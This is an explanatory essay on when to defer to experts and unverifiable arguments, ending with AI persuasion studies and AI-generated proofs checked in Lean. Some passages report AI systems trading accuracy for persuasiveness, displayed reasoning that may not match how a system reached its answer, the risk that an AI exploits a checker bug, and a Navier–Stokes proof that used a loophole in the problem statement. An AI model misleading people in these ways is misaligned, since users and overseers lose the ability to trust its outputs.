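Dorst and colleagues start from decisions instead. They propose that deferring to an expert means preferring, whatever the decision, to have it made with her probabilities rather than one's own. They prove that a person has this preference exactly when he satisfies a principle they call Total Trust:

estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate of X is at least t ≥ t

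X can be any quantity, such as next week's rainfall in inches. It can also stand for a claim, equalling 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An estimate of X is then the probability that the claim is true. The principle also applies to upper bounds, so if the expert's estimate is at most t, the listener's should be at most t.

Total Trust allows for modest experts because it doesn't require an exact match. If the patient learns that the better doctor is at least 80% confident that she is the better doctor, he can be 100% confident of this without breaking the rule. Total Trust also excludes the backwards forecaster, because when her probability for rain is at least 80%, the listener's is zero.

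Dorst earlier conjectured that a principle about probabilities alone would be enough, but he and his colleagues found a counterexample. A listener thinks three outcomes have probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. He trusts the expert on how likely any claim about the outcomes is, even on the assumption that some other claim is true. Someone offers him a bet that pays 29 on the first outcome, and loses 3 on the second and 13 on the third. The listener expects to lose 0.26 on average. But the expert has one of three possible sets of opinions, and she would expect to win with any of them. So the listener wouldn't want her to decide for him, even though he trusts her about each claim.

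Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own by every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable here if people always expect to score best by reporting what they really think. Expecting her to do better on one popular measure, such as the squared error of her probabilities, isn't enough. Dorst and colleagues prove the equivalence for one quantity at a time, and *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) considers measures that score all of an expert's estimates together.

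By this standard, the patient with the 100 questions shouldn't let the cardiologist decide everything. When she disagrees with him, she gives his answer a 10% chance of being right, but he gives it 14%. His 14% is more than Total Trust allows, and it is why he should have the allergy test that she would skip.

All of this assumes that the expert would decide in the listener's interests. A cardiologist might know much better than her patient how long he would live after an operation, but care more about the length of his life than he does. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that when an expert's values differ from one's own, whether to defer to her opinions and whether to let her decide are separate questions. Anyone considering handing over a decision then has to weigh the expert's better knowledge against her different aims.

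### Trusting Alice about rain

People rarely defer to anyone about everything. They might trust a forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. Dorst and colleagues therefore restrict their principles to particular questions. A listener totally trusts the forecaster about rain if Total Trust holds for every quantity that depends only on whether it rains.

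For example, suppose a farmer thinks there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow, and a forecaster called Alice will say either 60% or 40%. The farmer has noticed over many years that it always rains when she says 60% and never rains when she says 40%. He thinks she is very underconfident, so he won't adopt her probability as his own. But he still totally trusts her about rain. If her probability is at least 60%, his is 100%, and if it is at most 40%, his is zero.

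Suppose he gains £100 by cutting his hay if it stays dry and loses £120 if it rains. With a 50% chance of rain, he would lose £10 on average by cutting, so on his own he would leave the hay. If he lets Alice decide, she will cut it when she thinks there is a 40% chance of rain and leave it when she thinks there is a 60% chance. She will therefore cut it only when it is going to stay dry, which gives him an average gain of £50.

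The farmer would do at least as well to hear Alice's figure and decide for himself. If rain would cost him £200, Alice would leave the hay uncut even at a 40% chance of rain, while the farmer would know it was safe to cut. Letting her decide can't be worse than ignoring her, but he can sometimes do better by combining her forecast with what he knows about her.

An overconfident expert can also pass the test. Suppose another forecaster, Bob, is certain of rain on a quarter of days and certain of dry weather on another quarter, and is always right on those days. On the remaining days he says 60%, but it rains on only half of them. A farmer who hears "60%" should think 50%. But if he learns only that Bob's figure is at least 60%, he should think the chance of rain is two in three, so he still totally trusts Bob about rain. Bob's accuracy when he is certain makes up for the errors in his other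 forecasts.

Dorst and colleagues use a case like Bob's to show that local trust differs from Reflection even if the expert is sure of her expertise. The two principles are equivalent when people defer to such an expert on every question. In 2021 they believed, but had not yet proved, that someone who totally trusts an expert about a question should always let her make the decisions that depend on it.

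### When to set one's own reasons aside

Lackey thinks preemption is never the right response to an authority. Jäger and Dormandy allow it in some circumstances, such as when the layperson has no idea of the answer and the authority is known to be very reliable. The total evidence view gives the same result in that case, because the layperson has nothing to weigh against the authority's judgement.

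Preemption is also a useful rule for people who have reasons of their own but can't tell how good those reasons are. In the example, weighing his own opinion perfectly raises the patient's average score from 0.910 to 0.911. Now suppose he believes he is right 95% of the time, when he is still right only 60% of the time. He will give his opinion a likelihood ratio of 19, more than twice the cardiologist's, and side with himself in all 42 disagreements. He will then get 60 answers right instead of 90.

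If a patient knows something his doctor may not, such as how he once reacted to a drug, he can tell her and ask again. She can judge better than he can how much it matters, and once she has taken it into account, he has less reason to weigh it himself. But the rule of deferring to her should have an exception for advice as strange as taking 4,000 pills a day, and he will have to use his own judgement to recognise such advice.

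## Does a persuasive argument one cannot check give a reason to believe its conclusion?

Experts usually give reasons for what they recommend. Suppose the cardiologist tells her patient that one of his arteries has narrowed, that this is why he gets breathless on the stairs, and that patients like him did better after the operation in a large trial. He finds this convincing, but the only part he can check is that he gets breathless. The argument itself is one possible ground for believing that he needs the operation. The other is that his cardiologist was able to produce it, which may show that she knows her subject.

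### The argument and the performance

Goldman called these grounds direct and indirect argumentative justification. A listener has direct justification when he has good reason to believe the argument's premises and that they strongly support its conclusion. The patient seldom has direct justification. Even if he accepted all the premises, he would not know how strongly they support having an operation, or what a critic would say about them.

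For *indirect* justification, he infers from the way the cardiologist argues that she is probably an expert, and from her expertise that she is probably right. He does not have to judge the argument itself.

Goldman gave the example of a debate between two experts. One has an apparent rebuttal to all the evidence her opponent offers, but the opponent never manages to answer hers. A novice in the audience cannot tell whether the rebuttals are any good, but a likely explanation for why only one expert has them is that she knows more. Goldman thought this imbalance was reasonable, though not conclusive, evidence of expertise. He was warier of quick, smooth answers, which may show that an expert has already thought about the objections, or only that she is a practised debater.

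### What a convincing case is worth

For a listener who cannot check a convincing argument, its likelihood ratio depends on how often someone could make a convincing case for a true claim, and how often for a false one. Take a claim that he thinks has a 10% chance of being true:

| True claims with a convincing case | False claims with a convincing case | Likelihood ratio | Probability after hearing one |
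|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 68% |
| 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 15% |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |

Counting gives the same answers. Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 are true. If 5% of the false claims have a convincing case, the listener is convinced by 95 true claims and 45 false ones, so 68% of the claims that convince him are true. If 60% of the false claims have a convincing case, he is convinced by 95 true claims and 540 false ones, and the share that are true falls to 15%.

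The argument might sound equally good to him in all three situations, but they differ in how many false claims would have sounded just as good. The same speech is therefore stronger evidence from a halting specialist, who could hardly make a false claim sound plausible, than from a barrister who can make a case for almost anything.

The barrister's failures are more informative than successes. Suppose a speaker can make a convincing case for 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones. If the speaker fails to make a convincing case for a claim, the likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.40, or 1/8, and the probability that the claim is true falls from 10% to 1.4%.

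It also helps to hear both sides. Suppose that two speakers with this barrister's skill argue for and against the claim, and that each succeeds or fails independently of the other. If both are convincing, their arguments cancel out and the listener is back at 10%. If only the speaker in favour is convincing, the ratio is

(0.95 × 0.40) / (0.60 × 0.05) ≈ 12.7

and the probability rises to 58%. This supports what Goldman thought about the debater whose points go unanswered, and it is part of the appeal of having two AI systems debate in front of a judge. But it works only if speakers with a bad case sometimes run out of convincing things to say.

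### Polish for sale

Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that an expert's demeanour is an especially poor guide wherever people pay a lot for a convincing demeanour. The sophists of ancient Greece profited from this market, and it thrives today in legal systems where each side presents its own expert witnesses.

In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, Guerrero argues that coaching defeats indirect justification. Coaches prepare witnesses, salespeople and political candidates to seem more expert without making them so. Because the audience cannot follow the content, a coach can train an expert to answer every objection confidently, even when she has nothing of substance to say. Goldman's novice identifies the weaker expert by her failure to answer objections, which coaching prevents.

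Guerrero is mainly concerned with what he calls *strategic expertise contexts*. In these, an expert and a layperson both know which of them is the expert, and their interests differ enough to give the layperson some reason for doubt. For example, a doctor may want a patient to accept that a bad outcome was nobody's fault. Philosophers of testimony have mostly discussed cases more like a stranger giving directions, who has no reason to mislead anyone. Guerrero suspects that such cases are less common than strategic ones, though he admits that nobody has good data on this.

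Guerrero argues that Burge's default entitlement to believe what people say does not hold in strategic expertise contexts, where a layperson first needs evidence that the expert is competent and sincere. Guerrero also doubts that a listener who simply believes an expert in such a context gains knowledge, even if the expert knows the truth and tells it. The listener could easily have met a misleading expert and would not have noticed the difference.

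Making experts disclose their interests helps less than one might expect. Patients already know, for example, that surgeons earn money by operating. Guerrero prefers to tie an expert's interests to an outcome that laypeople can see. Many people feared that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000. The officials responsible for preparing China Southern Airlines' computers were to be in the air at that moment, which gave them a strong reason to do the job properly. Guerrero notes that arrangements like this mostly remove the need to trust what the expert says.

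He also proposes a public database of experts and their records, from which courts and journalists could choose experts at random. If 5 specialists out of 100 disagree with the rest, a lawyer who can pick any witness can always find one of the five, but a random draw would produce one only 5% of the time. The jury might hear the same testimony either way, but it would be much better evidence if the witness had been chosen at random.

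### Refusing to be persuaded

People who know they are easily persuaded might decide to ignore certain arguments. Scott Alexander defends this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, reposted on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2019). When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and thought it was obviously correct. He then thought the same of the rebuttals, and of the replies to the rebuttals.

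Alexander escaped Velikovsky's arguments by reading other cranks. Some were almost as convincing, but their theories contradicted one another. For example, Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should believe the professors.

Reading several cranks showed Alexander roughly how often false claims in this field sounded convincing to him. If four mutually exclusive theories all seem proven, at least three are false. He concludes, as in the last row of the table, that he should keep his earlier beliefs when false arguments convince him as easily as true ones. He can still count the professors' agreement as evidence, even though their arguments give him none.

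Alexander ignores arguments only in notoriously deceptive subjects that he knows little about. But he thinks people who are easier to out-argue should ignore arguments in many more subjects, since otherwise anyone persuasive could make them believe anything. He also approves of doctors who ignore exciting new studies until others have repeated and reviewed them.

Fantl (2018), in *The limitations of the open mind*, defends a similar attitude as a philosopher. He argues that people can still know something after spending a long time on an argument against it, finding it compelling, and failing to find any flaw in it. A well-known algebra trick is a simple example. Suppose that a and b are equal. Then:

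a² = ab

a² − b² = ab − b²

(a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b)

a + b = b

If a and b are both 1, the last line says that 2 = 1. A pupil who cannot find the mistake still knows that there is one, because she knows that 2 is not 1. (The last step divides both sides by a − b, which is zero.)

Fantl holds that lacking expertise can be a way of knowing that an argument is misleading. The likelihood ratio suggests how lacking expertise might at least help. Suppose an expert would find the flaw in 90% of unsound arguments and a layperson in only 10%, and neither would find a flaw in a sound one. If the expert finds no flaw, the likelihood ratio in favour of soundness is 1/0.1, or 10. If the layperson finds none, it is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, so he has hardly any new reason to doubt what he believed.

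Ballantyne, in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether being an amateur makes it easier to dismiss such arguments and still keep one's knowledge. A layperson who cannot judge the arguments against his belief may be equally unable to judge those in its favour, and so may never have known that it was true.

Fantl concludes that people should not listen with an open mind to an argument they know is misleading. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that doing so would mean being willing to change their confidence because of reasoning they know leads to a false conclusion. He thinks they sometimes should not engage with a closed mind either, because this can be manipulative or ineffective. McCormick, in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, is more favourable to closed-minded engagement. She argues that it can do good when harmful false beliefs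 are spreading and need not involve troubling deception.

### Dogmatism and lost truths

This attitude looks like dogmatism. Anyone who thinks he knows something can infer that every argument against it must be misleading, including those he has not heard yet, and he can reason this way even if his belief is false. Fantl uses the word himself, in a chapter called "A defense of (a different kind of) dogmatism". He defends people who really do have knowledge, but this does not help someone trying to find out whether he is one of them.

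The pupil can safely dismiss the algebra trick because she has much other evidence that 2 is not 1. A man who grew up with a political opinion may feel just as sure of it with far less evidence. Alexander points out that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. People there who rejected every claim that sounded weird would go on believing in astrology.

Ignoring arguments also means missing claims that are surprising but true. Take the 1,000 claims again, of which 100 are true. If 5% of the false claims have a convincing case, someone who ignores every argument avoids 45 false beliefs but misses 95 true ones. If 60% do, he avoids 540 false beliefs and still misses 95 true ones, so ignoring arguments looks much more reasonable.

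Alexander thinks that people who take every argument seriously are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but he accepts that only such people can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

A layperson can often avoid both mistakes by asking someone else to check. A convincing article claiming that a patient's tablets are dangerous might raise his probability that they are from 10% to only 15%. That may be too low for him to stop taking them, but it is high enough to justify showing the article to a pharmacist. This works only if some experts are willing to look at surprising arguments. The physicists who ignored Joe Weber's 1996 paper had good reasons, but they would not have found out from it if he had been right this time.

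### How persuasive AI systems have become

A convincing argument is weaker evidence for its conclusion when it comes from a more skilful persuader, and some AI systems are now very skilful. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people in four experiments involving 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them which it was. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved people's ratings compared with the control group, and how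 much further the AI systems moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI system and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

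The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The AI systems did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers held them to roughly the debaters' length and speed. These limits also cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Groups of persuaders that made more claims persuaded people more.

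In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and an AI system increased it by about 21 pence.

When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. The participants were paid volunteers exchanging messages with strangers, so these results may not apply to a patient talking to a doctor he has known for years.

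Policy proposals are not simply true or false, so the experiments do not show how often an AI system could make a false claim convincing. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which AI systems persuaded people both to believe conspiracy theories and to reject them. Someone who cannot check an AI system's claims should therefore learn very little from finding them persuasive, at least if somebody may have told the system which side to argue.

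### Persuasion and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier series of experiments that tested whether more persuasive AI systems are also less accurate. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to one of 19 language models about political issues. The researchers then used another model to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, after checking that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

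Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For example, the most persuasive instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence. With this instruction, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions. The researchers estimated that with the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

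The falsehoods do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. The models may have made more mistakes as they tried to pack in more facts. One training method made models more accurate without making them less persuasive, so a persuasive model does not have to be inaccurate. These models date from May 2025 or earlier. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

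In a 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. A novice who cannot tell facts from mistakes will give an expert credit for both. This is a problem for Goldman's indirect method, because a novice using it might well look for knowledge of many relevant facts as a sign of expertise.

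### Reasoning on display

Before answering, many AI systems write out what looks like their reasoning, which developers call a *chain of thought*. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that showing users this text can encourage them to defer when they should not. Phrases such as "I initially assumed" make the system seem like a person thinking, and so able to make a judgement on the user's behalf. Users who also believe that AI systems are more knowledgeable or objective than people then have a reason to accept that judgement.

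The paper makes an argument and reports no new data. It says that displayed reasoning does not necessarily increase deference, and that most of the evidence from everyday use is anecdotal. Its firmer evidence comes from other researchers' studies, mostly of explanations in medicine. In one, some participants who saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, about diagnosing skin conditions, explanations made laypeople more inclined to follow the AI system, while experienced doctors were better at resisting its wrong advice. These studies make the paper's claim plausible, but they tested several kinds of explanation, so they do not show how much difference a displayed chain of thought makes.

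Lack and colleagues also object that the displayed text may not describe how the system reached its answer. Users often see only a summary written by a smaller model. Such a mismatch would not matter to a reader who can assess every step, since a sound proof supports its conclusion however its author came up with it. A reader who cannot assess the steps can use them only as a sign that the system is competent, and that sign is useful only if the system would have displayed something less convincing when its answer was wrong.

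The paper recommends discouraging people from asking AI systems for reasons. In medicine, it proposes relying instead on well-designed studies of whether a system improves patients' health, just as doctors prescribe some drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands. This is sensible advice for a patient who cannot judge the reasons. But a cardiologist who reads them might notice that the system did not account for the patient's weak kidneys, and she could miss this if she saw only its recommendation.

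## How do mathematicians come to accept a proof that almost nobody can check?

Most mathematicians who use a theorem have never checked its proof. They believe the theorem because a few colleagues checked the proof or, increasingly, because a computer did. They rely on these checks even though a proof should be the easiest kind of expert argument to assess. A cardiologist's reasons depend on scans and trials that her patient never saw, but the reasons in a proof are all written down, and a trained reader can check that each step follows from earlier ones.

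### De Branges in Leningrad

In 1984 Louis de Branges of Purdue University announced a proof of the Bieberbach conjecture. The conjecture concerns functions of the form z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + … that never take the same value twice inside a circle of radius 1. Ludwig Bieberbach proved in 1916 that the size of a₂ is at most 2, and conjectured that the size of every aₙ is at most n. By 1984 mathematicians had proved this up to a₆.

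De Branges's proof was part of a book manuscript of nearly 400 pages. He had previously announced important results that turned out to be wrong, and few colleagues wanted to spend months looking for a mistake in this one. That spring he visited Leningrad, where a seminar of specialists went through the argument with him over several weeks and confirmed it. The published version was only 16 pages long.

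Hardwig used the case in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) to extend his argument from physics to mathematics. He argued that trust is often more basic than evidence or argument, because people can usually obtain evidence and arguments only by trusting somebody. In the summer of 1984, a mathematician from another field who wanted to use the theorem could rely on little except the word of a few people in Leningrad.

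The seminar's members were good people to rely on, though not entirely disinterested. De Branges had proved a stronger conjecture that one of them, Isaak Milin, had made years earlier. Milin stood to gain if the proof was right, but few people were better placed to find a mistake in it. Confidence in the theorem depends much less on the members' word today, because many other people soon read a 16-page proof of it.

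### "Simon says"

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain at least one arrangement of countries from a list of well over a thousand. A computer then took about 1,200 hours to show that none of these arrangements could occur in such a map.

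The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that nobody could survey the proof of the four-color theorem, meaning read it from beginning to end and be convinced. He imagined a Martian genius, Simon, who proves many theorems in the ordinary way and then starts announcing results whose proofs, he says, are too long to write down. The other Martians are so impressed by him that they accept "Simon says" as a reason to believe these results.

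Tymoczko thought that citing a computer was like the Martians citing Simon. People have better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon, but those grounds come from physics and engineering. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians know the four-colour theorem partly by experiment.

His conclusion is less specific to computers than it seems. A mathematician on the last page of a long proof relies on her memory and notes for the first page, and experience shows that both can fail. Burge thought memory could preserve the justification a proof provides without adding to it, and in 1998 he argued that a computer could do the same. People had also missed a significant error in the part of Appel and Haken's proof that they checked by hand. Ulrich Schmidt reported the error in 1981 after going through about 40% of that part, and Appel and Haken repaired it.

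### Referees who gave up

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills more of space than a greengrocer's pile of oranges, which fills about 74%. In 1998 Thomas Hales, with his student Samuel Ferguson, completed a proof consisting of about 300 pages of text and some three gigabytes of computer programs and data.

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of 12 referees. After four years, the head of the panel reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy". The journal still published the proof in 2005.

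Hales then started a project to write out the whole argument in a form that proof assistants could check. He estimated that it would take 20 person-years, and he and 21 co-authors finished it in 2014. During the project, Hales and some of these co-authors published a list of errors in the original proof, all of which they could repair. The referees had therefore been right about the conclusion but had missed mistakes in the argument, as one would expect from their verdict of "99% certain".

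### The abc conjecture

The abc conjecture concerns sums of two whole numbers with no common factor, such as 3 + 125 = 128. The only primes that divide any of these three numbers are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30. Here the sum is larger than the product, which is unusual. The conjecture states that, for any power greater than 1, the sum exceeds the product raised to that power in only finitely many cases.

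In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, about 500 pages in all, in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture. They used a theory he had developed largely alone, with its own vocabulary. Some mathematicians who studied the theory closely with him said they understood the proof and that it was correct. Most other number theorists couldn't follow it.

Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two leading specialists in neighbouring subjects, spent several days with Mochizuki in March 2018. Afterwards they were convinced that the proof of one statement, Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, had a gap that no small change could fill. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory. In 2021 a journal run by his institute published the papers. He was its chief editor but took no part in handling them. At the end of 2025 most number theorists outside his circle still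 did not accept the proof, and Mochizuki hoped that a version in Lean could settle the matter.

De Branges also had a long manuscript that other mathematicians doubted, but the people who vouched for him had not learned the subject from him, and once they were satisfied they could explain the proof to others. An outsider cannot tell whether Mochizuki's supporters understand something that Scholze and Stix missed or have absorbed a mistake of Mochizuki's. If they would accept Corollary 3.12 whether or not it was true, their agreement provides no evidence for it beyond his own word.

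### What a proof assistant does

A proof assistant makes it unnecessary to find readers who can follow every step. For example, it can check a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even.

Someone first writes the claim in a formal language, which requires defining "even". For example, n is even if n = k + k for some whole number k. The claim then becomes that if m = a + a for some a, and n = b + b for some b, then m + n = c + c for some c.

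Someone then supplies a derivation in which every step applies one of a fixed set of rules. The main idea here is to choose c = a + b. The remaining steps rearrange (a + a) + (b + b) into (a + b) + (a + b), using facts about addition already in the assistant's library. A person can write out these steps, let a search program find the routine ones, or get the whole derivation from an AI model.

Finally, a small program called the *core*, or kernel, checks that each step is a permitted use of a rule. It rejects a bad step no matter where the derivation came from. Hales's team used an assistant called HOL Light, whose core is only a few hundred lines long, for most of their proof, so people can read all of the core.

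This changes how people can divide the work. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how volunteers formalised the prime number theorem, which concerns how primes thin out among larger numbers. They worked from a "blueprint", a map of every statement in the proof and the statements it depends on. Software engineers with a few spare hours at the weekend could each take one statement and prove it. Because the core checked every piece, the volunteers didn't have to trust one another the way the engineer in Hardwig's chain of five had to trust the toxicologist.

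### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no cube is the sum of two other cubes, so long as all the numbers are positive. Here is a short proof in Lean that seems to refute it:

```
theorem fermat_is_wrong : ∃ a b c : ℕ, a^3 + b^3 = c^3 :=
  ⟨0, 1, 1, by norm_num⟩
```

The first line states that there are natural numbers a, b and c such that a³ + b³ = c³. The second line gives 0, 1 and 1 as an example and has Lean do the arithmetic. The core correctly accepts this, because 0³ + 1³ equals 1³. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and whoever wrote the statement forgot to exclude it. The name "fermat_is_wrong" is only a label and doesn't affect the check.

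If a definition is so flawed that nothing fits it, then every claim about "all such objects" is true and has a valid proof. Anyone can spot this mistake in two lines, but it is much harder to spot when the definition is hundreds of lines away from the claim.

In May 2025, González announced on a Lean discussion forum that he had formalised a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis (*MENTA v6*, 2025). This conjecture concerns where the zeta function equals zero and, if true, would reveal a great deal about how the primes are distributed. He said that the proof was complete, with none of the placeholders that Lean allows for missing steps. Five minutes later another user replied, quoting a line of the code labelled as a stub, or stand-in, for the zeta function. Even if Lean's core verifies a theorem about a stand-in, the theorem establishes nothing about the real zeta function.

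Mathematicians must also trust the software and the computer running it. Lean's core may contain a bug, or the computer may make an error. The author may also have added an extra axiom, an assumption that Lean accepts without proof, and a strong enough axiom can be used to prove anything. These risks are small when an honest person writes the proof, because a mistake is unlikely to match a bug by chance. They deserve more attention when an AI system has made a great many attempts to get a proof accepted, since one attempt might exploit a bug.

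### Seventeen million lines in a day

On November 20th 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines, and he published no version for people to read. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

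The next day the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, declared that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for this:

| What they had to establish | How they did so |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the version in Mathlib |
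| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| The code proves that statement | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version |
| The proof is valid | Several checkers, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted it |

The first was missing from González's project. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported on Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis the year before, so Alpöge and Claude could not have worded it to suit their proof. Loeffler and Stoll's project also proved Dirichlet's theorem about primes from its formal theory of zeta and L-functions. This is some evidence that the definitions are right, since placeholder definitions would be unlikely to support a real theorem.

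The checkers also guarded against a proof that exploits a bug. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is sound, according to the full statement reproduced in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026). The checkers worked from an exported file that contained only the proof and could not run any code, so nothing hidden in Alpöge's library could interfere with them. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that a public log kept by Andrew Sutherland of MIT showed that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. A few further checks were still running on November 22nd, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), but none of the completed ones had found an error.

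Using several checkers protects against only some kinds of mistake. Suppose each of two checkers would wrongly accept one invalid proof in 1,000. If their faults are independent, both will accept only one invalid proof in a million. But if the formal statement doesn't express the intended theorem, both will still accept a valid proof of it, and adding a third checker will not help.

This is very strong evidence that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and it doesn't depend on anyone understanding why. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof (IBTimes Australia, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven "Millennium" problems, including this one, still listed it as unsolved on November 22nd. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two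 years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

With a powerful enough computer, a mathematician can now check the steps without knowing any number theory. But to judge whether Mathlib's definitions are right, she still has to know both number theory and Lean, or trust someone who does.

### The Navier–Stokes loophole

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Another of the Clay Institute's problems is, roughly, whether a smooth flow that obeys them can ever "blow up", reaching infinite speed somewhere in a finite time. On September 8th 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased systems had proved that this can happen. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and another model then spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean.

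Mathematicians told NPR that they believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said, "The paper is not written for humans."

Mathematicians have since found no fatal error in the proof, but on October 6th a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge University published a study showing that the Lean code did not correspond to the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI said that its models might have found two proofs. If so, no computer has checked the argument in the paper, even though mathematicians may study it because "it has been checked in Lean".

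The other concern is whether OpenAI solved the right problem. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, explains that the official problem statement, written in 2000, can be satisfied in several ways. One of them allows an outside force to push the fluid, and OpenAI's proof relies on a very contrived force. Most experts wanted to know whether a fluid could blow up without one. Three other mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method can never answer that question, because the blow-up disappears when the force is removed. "The most important problem is unsolved," said Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago.

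The possible mistake was in the official problem statement, which experts had 26 years to examine. It probably mattered little while only people were working on the problem, since most of them preferred the version without a force anyway, but a system set to solve the problem as stated had no such preference.

### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6th 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, largely the work of an unreleased model, and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In late November about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs.

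OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The error ruined an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. The company also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI as saying that an internal audit found these problems, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

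Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but this counts only errors that somebody has found and could not quickly repair. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Few people have looked at many of them. Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in Lean and number theory at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts in his area. He considered seven relevant and found that only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

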